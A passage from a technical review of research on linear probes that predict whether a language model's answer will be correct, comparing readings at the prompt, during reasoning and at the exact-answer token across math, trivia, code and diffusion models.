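| AMC | 2,975 | 0.793 (60.3%) | 0.735 (77.8%) | 0.691 (83.7%) |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.767 (90.0%) | 0.660 (93.3%) | 0.680 (94.4%) |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.731 (40.0%) | 0.600 (83.3%) | 0.375 (93.3%) |

The headline average leaves out AMC, and the 30 AIME questions account for much of the average's decline. The AUROC did not fall on MATH. AMC is the strongest evidence of a real decline because it has many questions and its AUROC fell steadily, by 0.10.

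Even on AMC, it's hard to say why the probe got worse. Longer reasoning may make the outcome depend more on what the model happens to write, or the extra effort may fix the predictable failures and leave fewer, more varied ones. Lugoloobi and colleagues also trained probes to predict the success rate on AMC, and the rank correlation with the measured rate (1 means the same order, 0 no relationship) fell from 0.58 at low effort to 0.40 at high effort. But they measured each rate from only five samples. As more of the true rates approach 100%, five samples rank them poorly, so the correlation would fall even if the prompt states were just as informative.

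Changing the decoding policy had no consistent effect. As the previous section described, the average AUROC was higher for greedy answers than for majority voting with one model and lower with another, and the small AIME set makes both averages unreliable. For a third model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the two were nearly equal, at 0.79 and 0.80. The paper also concludes that success under a fixed policy is easier to predict than the success rate, based on comparing AUROCs above 0.7 with rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.64. That comparison doesn't support the conclusion, because the two scores use different scales and mostly come from different datasets.

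These predictions can still save money. Lugoloobi and colleagues used them to route each MATH question to one of two 7B models or to GPT-OSS-20B at low, medium or high effort. The router picks the option with the highest predicted success after subtracting a penalty for cost. At one setting it answered 91.7% of the questions correctly for $10.35, while using high effort for every question got 92.0% for $40.00. Most of the saving came from avoiding high effort, which doesn't require a probe, since using medium effort for every question got 91.4% for $11.78.

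### What an early score leaves open

These results don't show how much reading the response would add, because a probe that scores high before generation could still score higher later.

Suppose a probe matches the model's eventual answer 90% of the time, the accuracy Ashok and May targeted. With only one response per prompt, we can't tell which of two cases produced that result. In the first, every prompt leaves a 10% chance of the other answer, and which one the model gives depends on the explanation it writes. Reading the whole response would then lower the best possible Brier score by 0.09. In the second, every prompt fixes the answer completely, and the probe gets a tenth of them wrong. The response could then help only by making the answer easier to detect, as under greedy decoding.

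Ashok and May accept that some prompts won't contain enough information to predict the answer, unless the explanation has no influence on it. Their system therefore generates a response when the probe is unsure, so the 90% figure excludes the questions on which generation might help most.

A direct test would train the same kind of probe at the last prompt token and at a later token, preferably before the model has stated its answer, using the same responses, labels and split of questions. None of these four studies makes this comparison. Lugoloobi and colleagues list the lack of probing during generation as a limitation, and Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest probing along the reasoning as future work. The comparison would be most informative for multi-step math and long programs, because a one-word answer has almost no later tokens to probe.

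## The case that the written answer adds information

For short answers, researchers have run the direct test described above, training the same kind of probe on activations from before and after generation for the same responses. In the largest of these comparisons, moving the probe from the end of the question to the end of the answer raised its AUROC by about 0.11 on average. Whether that gain is useful depends on its source, because a probe that reads a finished answer may be checking it rather than forecasting.

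### Judging before and after answering

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) contains an early version of the comparison, between two ways for a model to judge itself. P(IK), short for "probability that I know", uses only the question. The researchers sampled 30 answers per question and trained an extra output on the model, called a value head, to predict whether the model would answer correctly. P(True) is measured after an answer exists, using a prompt that shows the question with a proposed answer and asks whether that answer is true or false. The score is the probability the model assigns to "True".

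P(IK) estimates the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, while P(True) estimates the probability that one particular answer is correct. P(IK) is also trained, whereas P(True) is only prompted, so comparing the two scores doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the answer.

A method that sees the answer can still score worse than one that reads only the question. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) tested P(True) and trained probes on ten datasets, using four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. P(True) had a lower AUROC than a question-only probe in 38 of the 40 model-dataset combinations. Kadavath and colleagues' models included one with 52 billion parameters, and larger models may judge their own answers better.

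### Semantic entropy: predicting uncertainty

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, compared the two positions for a different target. Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to one question vary in meaning. To compute it, they sample ten answers and group those that mean the same thing, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" go together. If a share $p_k$ of the answers falls in group $k$, the semantic entropy is

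$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k.$$

Ten answers that all mean Paris give an entropy of 0, and an even split between two cities gives about 0.69. Kossen and colleagues divide questions into high-entropy and low-entropy groups and train a linear probe to distinguish them. The probe uses hidden states from a separate greedy decoding run, taken either at the last prompt token or at the last answer token before the end-of-sequence marker.

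AUROCs at the end of the answer ranged from about 0.7 to 0.95 across models and datasets, slightly higher than at the last prompt token.

That small advantage must come from the later state making the uncertainty easier for a linear probe to read, not from new information about the target. Semantic entropy describes the whole distribution of answers to a question, and the prompt and sampling settings determine that distribution.

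Kossen and colleagues also trained probes to predict whether the greedy answer was correct, and these performed similarly at the two positions. The answers in that experiment averaged only about 15 characters, so the model had written very little by the later position. The result is still a counterexample to the idea that the written answer always improves prediction.

Kossen and colleagues think a probe for Llama-2-7B scored so well on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, largely by recognizing yes-or-no questions. BioASQ contains many of these, and they tend to have low entropy because only a few different answers are possible.

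Low uncertainty also doesn't imply correctness, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and trained probes to recognize different patterns of answers. The AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for recognizing questions that produced more than ten distinct answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for recognizing questions where the same wrong answer made up at least half of the samples. Because the probes detected scattered answers much better than consistent mistakes, a good score for predicting semantic entropy doesn't show that a probe would predict correctness equally well.

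### The exact-answer token

The strongest evidence that the answer adds information comes from Orgad and colleagues' main experiment, in which probes predict whether a response is correct. They let the models answer freely instead of forcing a one-word reply. In a response that begins "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the exact answer is "Hartford", because changing that word would change whether the response is correct. Earlier probes usually read the last token of the response, which might belong to a remark about the city's history.

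They trained logistic regressions at several positions and chose the best layer for each position. The table gives the AUROC at the end of the question, then at the last token of the exact answer.

| Dataset and task | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA: trivia | 0.74 → 0.84 | 0.76 → 0.85 | 0.73 → 0.82 | 0.77 → 0.83 |
| HotpotQA: questions that combine facts | 0.72 → 0.80 | 0.80 → 0.85 | 0.71 → 0.81 | 0.78 → 0.83 |
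| HotpotQA with source documents | 0.56 → 0.74 | 0.63 → 0.75 | 0.53 → 0.77 | 0.60 → 0.76 |
| Natural Questions with source documents | 0.70 → 0.81 | 0.85 → 0.86 | 0.66 → 0.75 | 0.75 → 0.78 |
| Movies: who played a role | 0.77 → 0.78 | 0.74 → 0.81 | 0.78 → 0.80 | 0.76 → 0.85 |
| Math: math problems | 0.83 → 0.96 | 0.72 → 0.92 | 0.80 → 0.96 | 0.72 → 0.95 |
| Winobias: which profession a pronoun means | 0.78 → 0.89 | 0.82 → 0.92 | 0.77 → 0.91 | 0.80 → 0.93 |
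| Winogrande: what a pronoun refers to | 0.51 → 0.69 | 0.71 → 0.84 | 0.48 → 0.65 | 0.65 → 0.78 |
| NLI: whether one sentence implies another | 0.88 → 0.84 | 0.79 → 0.93 | 0.91 → 0.94 | 0.74 → 0.91 |
| IMDB: whether a film review is positive | 0.81 → 0.95 | 0.96 → 0.97 | 0.68 → 0.97 | 0.87 → 0.96 |

The answer token did better in 39 of the 40 combinations. On Math, the gain ranged from 0.13 to 0.23.

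Probing the last generated token helped much less. It scored only 0.02 higher on average than probing the end of the question, and it scored lower in 12 of the 40 combinations. Scores were high right after the prompt, fell as the response began, peaked at the exact answer, then dropped and partially recovered near the end. This suggests that most of the gain depends on the answer itself rather than on a gradual buildup of information.

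The token just before the exact answer and the first token of the answer would be the most useful positions for separating forecasting from checking. Orgad and colleagues report that both did worse than the last answer token, but their tables don't include scores for either. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) probes the token just before the exact answer, the last token of the exact answer and the final token of the response. It finds consistent trends at all three, so its conclusions don't depend on which one is probed, though accuracy may still differ between them.

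Orgad and colleagues' method for finding the exact answer may inflate the gain somewhat. For open-ended questions, their software first searched the response for the reference answer and used a language model to extract the answer only if that search failed. Correct and incorrect answers could therefore have slightly different boundaries, which a probe might detect. This difference is unlikely to explain most of the gain, because IMDB answers come from a fixed set of labels and the gain there was still at least 0.09 for three of the four models.

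On some tasks, a much simpler method, using the probability of the least likely token in the exact answer, also matched the answer-token probe. On TriviaQA, it gave AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.82 for the two base models (those without instruction tuning), against 0.84 and 0.82 for the probes. On Math, the probes did much better, with 0.96 for both models against 0.84 and 0.78 for the simpler method.

### Which answer came out, and whether it is right

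A later probe can gain by learning which answer the model happened to sample, or by checking an answer that is now visible. To separate these, let $c(x,a)$ be 1 if answer $a$ to question $x$ is correct and 0 otherwise. If the model gives answer $a$ with probability $P(a\mid x)$, the success probability is

$$p_0 = \sum_a P(a\mid x)\,c(x,a).$$

Suppose the model outputs "Hartford" in 60% of its samples and "New Haven" in the other 40%. Before generation, the best possible forecast of correctness is 0.6. Reading the answer removes the uncertainty about $a$, but this helps only if the probe can evaluate $c(x,a)$, that is, identify which city is correct.

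Greedy decoding involves no random sampling, so the prompt already determines the answer. If a probe is more accurate after the answer is written than before, that can only be because an answer is easier to check than to predict.

In the WinoBias sentence "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design," for example, "she" means the developer. Before the model answers, the probe has to predict whether the model will choose correctly. Once the model has written "the designer", the probe only has to detect that the answer doesn't fit the sentence.

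Orgad and colleagues object to probes at the last prompt token partly because sampled answers to the same question can differ in correctness. That is a real limitation, but their main experiment used greedy decoding, which gives one answer per question, so the gain of 0.11 in the table must come from checking the written answer.

In a second experiment, Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 responses to each question and used the answer-token probe to pick the one most likely to be correct. A prompt-only probe would give all 30 the same score, so it could do no better than picking at random. Choosing with the answer-token probe improved accuracy on all three datasets (TriviaQA, Winobias and Math). The gain reached 30 to 40 percentage points in some groups of questions, including those where correct and incorrect answers were about equally common. On TriviaQA, the gain was minimal for questions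 the model already usually answered correctly.

This within-question comparison is the clearest evidence that the written answer contains information a prompt-only probe can't have. But the probe reads each answer after the model has written it, so the experiment only shows that the probe can check answers. Showing that it can forecast them requires a test on prefixes that don't yet contain the answer, which the next section covers.

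The ability to check answers also appears fairly specific to the task. When Orgad and colleagues applied a probe trained on one dataset to another, it rarely beat a score based on the model's output logits (the scores the model assigns to tokens before converting them to probabilities). The exceptions were mostly pairs of similar tasks, such as two sets of factual questions.

### Code has no single answer token

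A single wrong character anywhere in a program can make it fail, so code has no obvious answer word like "Hartford". *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* therefore compares probes at several positions. Four open-weight models each wrote ten programs for each of 1,055 problems from LiveCodeBench and 1,140 from BigCodeBench, which tests the use of software libraries. The probes try to predict correctness, meaning that a program passes all of the benchmark's tests.

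Some probes use the final-layer state at one of the four response positions listed earlier (the start and end of the response, and the start and end of its code). Others combine the states at two of these positions. The most complex probe is an LSTM, a neural network that processes a sequence in order. It takes the states from the start of the code to the end of the response.

The best single-token probe reached an AUROC of 0.90 on LiveCodeBench, and the sequence models gave no consistent improvement. This makes sense if the state at a late token already summarizes the program. The LSTM also had limited training data, which covered only about 630 LiveCodeBench problems. An earlier study of the same four token positions, which the thesis summarizes, found that the choice mattered in shallow layers but made little difference in deeper ones. The last code token often gave the best results there.

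The thesis supports reading one well-chosen token instead of the whole sequence, but it has no probe at a prompt token, so it doesn't show how much information the program adds beyond the prompt. Its AUROC of 0.90 after generation is not clearly better than the 0.81 to 0.91 that the pre-generation probes in the previous section reached on LiveCodeBench, though the comparison is loose because those probes used different models and rules for success. Nearly all of the success–failure pairs in the thesis's test set also come from different problems, so a probe could rank most of them correctly by recognizing which problems are hard.

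The thesis has some evidence that the states reflect the code itself. Another language model repaired failed LiveCodeBench programs from two of the models with as few changes as possible, and the lines it changed counted as faulty. In these programs, the three lines that a probe rated most suspicious included a faulty one up to 81% of the time. Problem difficulty can't explain a ranking of lines within one program. However, 42% of the lines in Qwen3-Coder's failed programs counted as faulty, so three lines picked at random would often include one too.

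### Diffusion models and gradual gains

Diffusion language models allow another comparison because they don't write from left to right. They start with a fully masked response and fill it in over many passes, called denoising steps. In *Probing Functional Correctness in Diffusion Language Models*, an ACL student workshop paper, Chiu and Liu (2026) probed two such models at seven points during a 128-step process.

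At step 0, the diffusion model has processed the prompt but hasn't filled in any of the response. For comparison, Chiu and Liu trained a probe on the last prompt token of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an autoregressive model, to predict whether the diffusion models' outputs would be correct. MBPP is a set of short Python tasks, and the JSON task asks for data in a specified format.

| Task | Qwen, last prompt token | LLaDA-8B, step 0 → best step | Dream-7B, step 0 → best step |
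|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | 0.74 | 0.78 → 0.85 | 0.80 → 0.84 |
| GSM8K | 0.69 | 0.71 → 0.79 | 0.71 → 0.82 |
| MBPP | 0.76 | 0.76 → 0.84 | 0.76 → 0.87 |
| ARC | 0.67 | 0.67 → 0.75 | 0.61 → 0.71 |

The prompt state of Qwen, an ordinary language model, predicted the diffusion models' results about as well as their own step-0 states did. Since Qwen has no access to what another model will write, the early signal probably reflects how hard the prompt is. In another test that supports this, Chiu and Liu started five versions of each JSON response with different random seeds, scored them after step 1 and finished only the one with the highest score. Accuracy did not improve (a 0.0% gain), so the probe's scores did not identify which attempt would succeed.

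Denoising then raised the AUROC by 0.08 to 0.11 on math, code and science questions, and by less on JSON. Choosing the best layer and part of the response exaggerates these scores slightly. When Chiu and Liu made that choice on separate data, the AUROC fell by 0.01 on average and by as much as 0.07 in one JSON setting.

Chiu and Liu conclude that diffusion models build up information about correctness in a way that is "absent in single-pass AR decoding", where AR (autoregressive) means ordinary token-by-token generation. Their experiment doesn't test this, because they read the ordinary model's state only at the last prompt token and couldn't have seen a gain later in its response. Researchers can probe such a model at any generated token, although Chiu and Liu write that it has no analogous point for comparison.

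Orgad and colleagues did that and often found larger gains in ordinary models. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on Math, the AUROC rose from 0.72 at the end of the question to 0.92 at the exact answer. The pattern differs in that the AUROC peaks at the answer instead of rising gradually, but ordinary decoding clearly can make correctness easier to predict. A later section covers whether it does so steadily during long reasoning.

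The diffusion gains may also come partly from checking visible answers. On ARC, the probe's AUROC for Dream stayed near 0.61 for most of the process and jumped to 0.71 at the final step. A classifier that used only the letter Dream had chosen reached 0.68, and one that also used the output's length and format reached 0.725, slightly better than the probe. The late jump may therefore largely reflect the probe learning which letter the model picked. On GSM8K, the same kind of text-based classifier reached only 0.57 for Dream, against 0.82 for the probe, so surface features explain much less of the gain there. The probe could still be checking the worked solution, because the study doesn't separate states before and after the answer appears.

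### Why a better score can come too late

Better probe predictions at the exact-answer token don't necessarily help anyone intervene earlier, because the model has already produced the answer by then. If the answer comes after a long explanation, stopping at that point saves only the text that would have followed. If the software displays tokens as the model produces them, the user may already have read the mistake.

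Finding the token can also take extra work. When Orgad and colleagues' software couldn't match an open-ended answer to the reference, it passed the complete response to a language model to extract the answer. A deployed system has no reference answer, so it would need to extract the answer from every open-ended response. In a trial on 1,000 TriviaQA questions, four models successfully extracted answers from their own responses 95% to 99% of the time. Extraction is therefore feasible, but it happens after generation. The last generated token requires no extraction, but probing it beat probing the end of the question by only 0.02 on average.

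Early predictions leave time to act but are wrong more often than later ones. Chiu and Liu simulated a system that stops generating when the probe is at least 80% confident that the output will fail. On the JSON task, the system could stop almost immediately, but the probe misclassified 26.5% of LLaDA's outputs. On GSM8K, the system often needed more denoising steps before the probe reached 80% confidence.

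A late probe is still useful for decisions that can wait for a complete response, such as withholding a wrong answer, replacing it or choosing among several samples. For these uses, the alternatives include other checks on finished text, such as running a program's tests or looking up a fact. Choosing among samples also takes more computation, because the model has to generate several responses, 30 times as many in Orgad and colleagues' experiment.

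## Does the probe predict the response or the difficulty of the question?

If a model gets easy questions right and hard ones wrong, a probe can predict its success by detecting which questions are hard for the model, without any information about the particular response. Applying the probe to tokens in the response doesn't rule this out, because the states at those tokens also carry information about the question.

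### An early signal that vanishes within questions

David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, trained probes on the first tokens of solutions to 1,500 MATH problems, half of them easy and half hard. After four reasoning tokens, the probes predicted eventual correctness with an AUROC of 0.84. David concludes that models track their own progress before they put it into words.

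Four tokens into a solution, the probe has hardly any progress to track. Its score also fell from 0.84 on the full sample to 0.77 on the easy half and 0.72 on the hard half, as we'd expect if part of the 0.84 came from telling easy problems from hard ones. David collected only one greedy response per problem, so we can't tell from the data whether the probe distinguishes two attempts at the same problem.

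Bulut made that comparison with the 256 responses per problem from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The pooled AUROC of 0.849 after four tokens, reported earlier, comes from a probe that closely follows David's method. Bulut used the same probe to rank responses within each of the 22 problems that had enough successes and failures. The AUROC was 0.496 (95% interval 0.466 to 0.527), and it stayed near chance at all ten positions tested, up to token 512.

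A probe trained across problems might never learn what distinguishes two attempts at the same problem. To check this, Bulut subtracted each problem's average state from the states of its responses and trained new probes on what remained. These reached an AUROC of 0.556 at token 32 and did slightly worse at later positions. Bulut also trained a separate probe for each of 22 problems, and three stood out, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.92 after four tokens. In two of those three, the failed responses were four to six times shorter than the successful ones. The model had apparently answered without much reasoning, which was already detectable in the first few tokens.

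A preregistered test on two other small models gives weaker support. Bulut's baseline used the benchmark's difficulty rating, the topic, simple statistics about the problem's text, and which model was answering. It reached an AUROC of 0.83. Adding fifteen measurements from the first 512 generated tokens, such as the entropy of the model's predictions, raised this to 0.85. The interval for this gain runs from −0.054 to 0.167, so the test doesn't rule out a moderate effect.

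A probe can also predict correctness from properties of the question other than difficulty. Some of Kazei's questions concern events after the model's training data ends. If all the other questions were easy, a probe could predict correctness by detecting a recent date. Kazei therefore added obscure questions about older facts, which the model often gets wrong, and tested the probe only on questions about older facts.

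### Two errors in an earlier design

Kirin looked for an early signal in Ouro-RLTT, a looped model that passes each token through the same 48 layers four times. Each pass starts from the output of the one before. Kirin's main correctness probe reads three layers on all four passes and averages over tokens, which gives 24,576 numbers per answer. The loops give the probe more places to read, but the method would work much the same way on an ordinary transformer.

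The main task uses synthetic logic questions like the valve example. Kirin sampled four answers to each question at temperature 0.7 and put all four in the same set, either training or test.

The original design placed the probe just before the final-answer line. On 680 questions, hidden states raised the AUROC by 0.111 over surface features such as the answer's length and token confidence (the log-probabilities of the sampled tokens). But in an audit, more than half of the answers had already stated the correct conclusion before that line, and at least one answer did so on 451 of 503 questions. The gain could therefore come from checking an answer the model had already stated. The model also often wrote an empty "FINAL ANSWER:" template before it began to reason, so cutting the text at that line sometimes removed the reasoning.

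In GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the label leaked in a different way. To keep the right number out of the text the probe read, Kirin cut off each answer where the reference number first appeared, or at the final-answer marker if that came earlier. The grader used the same number to decide whether the answer was correct, so the length of the text depended on the label the probe was supposed to predict.

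The second error was a token limit so low that many unfinished math answers were labeled wrong. When Kirin reran the protocol on 600 other problems with a higher limit, 747 of the 2,400 answers were right even though the original protocol labeled them wrong.

A probe could exploit such labels because hidden states contain information about response length. *How Much is Left?* (2026) trained linear probes to predict how many tokens a model still had to write. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, their average error was 18% smaller than that of always guessing the median. Cutting answers off can also greatly affect accuracy. In *The Coupling Tax* (2026), with a 512-token limit on GSM8K, 99.0% of the responses that finished were correct, compared with 31.8% of those that hit the limit.

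David also limited responses to 512 new tokens, and 566 of the 1,500 responses were unfinished at that point. The accuracies David gives for Qwen3-8B imply about 620 wrong answers. If the grader counted responses that hit the limit as wrong, most of those wrong answers could be unfinished solutions. Bulut's reconstruction used responses with a limit of 32,000 tokens and had a similar pooled AUROC, so truncation probably doesn't fully explain David's result.

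One remedy is to treat unfinished responses as a separate outcome. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) predicts the probabilities of a correct completion, an incorrect completion and no completion within a given token budget. It records the eventual correctness of a response that hits the limit as unknown. Kirin excludes responses without a parseable final answer from the logic tests. This avoids the false labels but restricts the results to responses that finish, which made up 70% of responses in the larger of the two later experiments.

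### The first 48 tokens

For the new tests, Kirin wrote a detector that flags responses that have already stated a conclusion, for example with "the answer is C" or "cannot be determined". The probe reads hidden states averaged over the prompt and the first 48 tokens of the response. Kirin used 48 tokens because that was the longest prefix at which at least 75% of the training responses had not yet stated a conclusion. Kirin fixed this rule before generating any data and applied it without looking at which responses were correct. The test includes only responses that have not stated a conclusion within those 48 tokens and later give a parseable answer.

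On the first set of 599 questions, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token confidence, a gap of 0.243 (95% interval 0.129 to 0.365). Only 45 of the 412 held-out answers were incorrect. The detector missed one answer format, but removing the 15 affected answers left the gap almost unchanged.

However, token confidence is a poor baseline for difficulty. The number of rules needed to prove the statement and the length of the prompt gave an AUROC of 0.686 without hidden states. Adding the hidden states to a baseline that included these two features raised the AUROC by 0.073, but the interval of −0.014 to 0.162 included zero.

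Kirin also had to fix the combined probe for that check. The probe had compressed the surface features together with 24,576 hidden dimensions, which left the surface features with almost no weight. From then on, Kirin compressed only the hidden states and added the other features afterwards. Because Kirin ran the difficulty check after seeing the main result, a fair test needed new questions.

### What the opening adds to the prompt

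The second set has 1,164 questions from the two hardest levels of the task. This time Kirin included six features of each question in the baseline: the correct option, prompt length, proof depth, and the numbers of variables, facts and rules. A deployed system wouldn't know the correct option, but a fair comparison should include it because the hidden states contain information about it.

| Information available to the predictor | AUROC on the second set |
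|---|---|
| Token confidence over the first 48 tokens | 0.530 |
| Token confidence and question features | 0.681 |
| Hidden states through the first 48 tokens | 0.683 |
| Token confidence, question features and those hidden states | 0.734 |
| Token confidence, question features and the last-prompt-token state | 0.709 |
| All of the above | 0.758 |

The hidden states alone did no better than token confidence plus a few facts about the question. Combining the two sources gave 0.734, a gain of 0.053, which suggests that they don't contain exactly the same information. The interval for that gain is −0.006 to 0.109, but it excluded zero in 16 of 31 equally valid ways of dividing the questions for cross-validation.

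The last two rows give the most direct estimate of what generation adds. Adding the states through the first 48 generated tokens to a baseline that already included the last-prompt-token state raised the AUROC by 0.049 (interval 0.008 to 0.089). This result is also somewhat fragile, since the interval excluded zero in only 22 of the 31 divisions. Similar comparisons gave gains of 0.056 on the first set and 0.034 on GSM8K, but both intervals included zero.

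The 0.049 is an imperfect measure of what generation adds. The baseline includes token confidence, which comes from the generated text, so it may already capture some of the benefit of generation. But the averaged states cover the whole prompt, and earlier prompt tokens may contribute information that the last one doesn't preserve. I expect both effects to be small, but the experiment doesn't measure them.

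Another result from the first set suggests that much of the signal concerns the question. Kirin trained a probe to predict which option the model would choose, then applied it to 155 wrong answers. The probe picked the correct option 70% of the time and the option the model chose only 17% of the time. Most of the model's answers are correct, so the probe had mainly learned to recognize the right option. At 48 tokens, far more information about the solution could be read from the states than about the model's upcoming mistake.

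### Two answers to the same question

These pooled scores barely measure whether the probe can distinguish correct from incorrect answers to the same question. The second set's held-out data contained 59 incorrect and 676 correct answers, which form about 40,000 pairs of one incorrect and one correct answer, and only 73 of those pairs came from the same question.

On those 73 pairs, drawn from 43 questions, Kirin's probe scored the correct answer higher 74% of the time, with an interval of 64% to 83%. Token confidence and question features did so 52% of the time. A score based only on the prompt is the same for both answers, so the probe's advantage must come from the 48 generated tokens. When Kirin scored every answer with a probe that hadn't been trained on that answer's question, the correct answer scored higher 71% of the time over 237 pairs, and 68% of the time over 209 pairs on the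 first set. Question difficulty therefore can't explain everything the probe predicts on this task.

The probe may be detecting something fairly simple, though. In 78% of the 237 pairs, the incorrect answer reached its conclusion earlier than the correct one. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly, but only 52% of the rest. The conclusions almost always came after the 48 tokens, so the probe wasn't detecting the conclusions themselves. Kirin suggests that the model may be rushing toward a wrong answer, which resembles the short failed responses in two of Bulut's problems. A rushed opening is information about the response, but a probe could detect it without detecting whether the reasoning is sound. Kirin's timing analysis was done after the result was known, so it needs confirmation on new data.

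The visible text contains much of the same information. A classifier that used only weighted counts of words and character sequences in the prompt and first 48 tokens ranked 75% of the 73 pairs correctly. DeBERTa-v3-large, a language model that Kirin fine-tuned on the same text, ranked 72% correctly. It also matched the probe across questions, with an AUROC of 0.701 against 0.683. A smaller fine-tuned Qwen model did worse on both tests. On the first set, DeBERTa's score fell from 0.770 to 0.523 when Kirin labeled answers by their first conclusion instead of their last. The text classifiers were less consistent than the probe, but on the second set there is no evidence that the hidden states contained information that a good text classifier would miss.

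The early signal also loses its value if the operator can wait for all four answers to a question to finish. Kirin built a baseline from the finished answers' agreement, length and confidence, along with features of the question. Adding the 48-token probe to this baseline did not measurably improve decisions about which answers to trust.

Other measures also separate questions better than they separate responses to the same question. Zhou and colleagues averaged token certainty, which summarizes how strongly a model favors its most likely next tokens, over complete responses from five reasoning models. Their best measure scored 0.740 at ranking questions by accuracy (0.5 is chance), but its within-question AUROC was only 0.615. Part of that difference came from questions a model always answered correctly or always got wrong. Without them, the score across questions fell to 0.666, and the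 remaining difference was no longer clear. For short openings of responses, the within-question AUROC was close to chance.

Probes can detect differences in correctness between finished responses to the same problem. In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) compared passing and failing programs written for the same problem. Their probes reached within-problem AUROCs of 0.842 for DiffuCoder-7B, a diffusion model, and 0.677 for Qwen2.5-Coder. The models' own confidence did about as well, at 0.838 and 0.703. The DiffuCoder result comes from only 19 problems, and the researchers chose the best layer on the same data they used for scoring. Because the probes read complete programs, these results don't show that correctness can be predicted early.

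### GSM8K and a second checkpoint

Kirin's result has not yet extended beyond the logic task. On 2,000 GSM8K training problems, with a cut at 96 tokens, the probe scored the correct answer higher in 53% of 253 within-question pairs, with an interval of 45% to 61% that includes chance. The model solves about 95% of these problems, so few have both correct and incorrect answers. The timing of the conclusion also hardly distinguished right from wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.53 against 0.78 on the logic task. If the logic probe mostly detects haste, we'd expect a weak result on GSM8K.

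The second checkpoint was Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, which was trained further with reinforcement learning to produce Ouro-RLTT. On the same 1,164 logic questions, its probe ranked 57% of 102 pairs correctly, with an interval of 46% to 67%. Only 47% of this model's responses reached a final answer within the token limit. The responses also had to be cut at 32 tokens, and in most of 20 sampled openings, the model was still adding invented options to the prompt's list instead of reasoning. The test therefore can't show whether the signal is absent from this checkpoint or whether the openings contained too little reasoning to predict from.

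All the positive within-question evidence from Kirin's study comes from one 2.6-billion-parameter checkpoint and one family of synthetic logic questions with three possible answers. Larger models may rush less, or their mistakes may show in other ways, and open-ended problems allow many more kinds of mistakes. Ouro-RLTT's weights aren't public, so other researchers can analyze Kirin's saved features and predictions but can't generate new answers from the same model.

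## Does accuracy rise while a model reasons toward an answer?

Kirin's main test stops after 48 tokens, before most of the reasoning. Other researchers have probed models throughout the chain of thought. In the studies that continue to the answer, probe accuracy mostly changes little through the middle of the reasoning and rises when the model is about to state its answer or has just done so.

### From the prompt to the last tenth of the response

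Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison in *Knowing Before Saying*. They had instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B solve math problems step by step at temperature zero. The problems came from AQuA (multiple-choice algebra), Cn-k12 (Chinese school exams) and Olympiad (competition problems). For each model and problem set, they kept equal numbers of right and wrong responses, so guessing would be 50% accurate. Human annotators graded the responses in Llama's test sets, and GPT-4o mini graded the rest.

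Afzal and colleagues trained the probe, a small neural network, on the model's states at the last prompt token and then at every tenth of the response. For comparison, they trained BERT, an older text classifier, on the words alone. The table gives the percentage of test responses that the probe and BERT each classified correctly.

| Model and problem set | BERT, prompt only | Probe, prompt only | Probe at 50% | Probe at 90% | Probe at 100% |
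|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, AQuA | 53.5 | 60.0 | 60.1 | 65.7 | 69.4 |
| Llama, Olympiad | 69.1 | 76.4 | 76.5 | 73.8 | 75.9 |
| Llama, Cn-k12 | 66.2 | 69.1 | 67.2 | 68.9 | 70.9 |
| Mistral, AQuA | 60.1 | 64.7 | 65.1 | 67.4 | 80.2 |
| Mistral, Olympiad | 68.8 | 71.8 | 74.2 | 75.5 | 75.9 |
| Mistral, Cn-k12 | 65.5 | 67.1 | 67.8 | 67.6 | 71.4 |

Accuracy rose by an average of 1.6 points across the six rows between the prompt and the 90% mark, then by another 4.1 points in the last tenth. Each test set has 1,000 responses, so a single accuracy figure is uncertain by about three points either way, and most of the changes before the 90% mark could be noise. Llama's gain on AQuA is the most likely to be real and to come from the reasoning itself.

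The largest increase, from 67.4% to 80.2% for Mistral on AQuA, occurred because Mistral often wrote that the question must contain a mistake when its result matched none of the options. BERT could detect this too, and its accuracy rose from 60.1% on the prompt to 71.8% on the full response.

The probe's accuracy on AQuA also dipped unexpectedly after the first tenth of the response, to 51.5% for Llama and 54.4% for Mistral, and recovered by the 20% mark. The model's state at that token is apparently a poor input for the probe.

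Two features of the design bias the comparison in opposite directions. For each problem set, Afzal and colleagues chose the layer whose probe was most accurate before generation, which favors the early reading. They took the later readings at fixed percentages of the response, which favors those readings because a token's position can then reveal the response's total length. For example, a state 200 tokens in at the halfway mark must come from a 400-token response, and a probe could use that length to predict correctness if wrong responses tend to be longer. An operator couldn't take such a reading during generation, because the halfway mark isn't known until the response ends.

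Response length may matter here because Afzal and colleagues stopped every response at 512 tokens. Llama's Olympiad responses averaged 402 tokens, so many probably hit the limit, and a response that ends before giving an answer would presumably count as wrong. For both models, the probe's accuracy before generation was highest on Olympiad, which had the longest responses, and lowest on AQuA, which had the shortest. We'd expect this pattern if the probe partly predicts which responses will be cut off. Cutoffs would also help explain why the end of an Olympiad response adds so little to the probe's accuracy, since a cut-off response has no final answer to check. But Olympiad problems may simply vary more in difficulty, which would also make success easier to predict from the prompt.

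### Getting close to an intermediate answer

Reasoning models often reach an answer and then try again, so one response can contain several intermediate answers. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) split reasoning traces at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", then used Gemini 2.0 Flash to extract and grade the answer in each piece.

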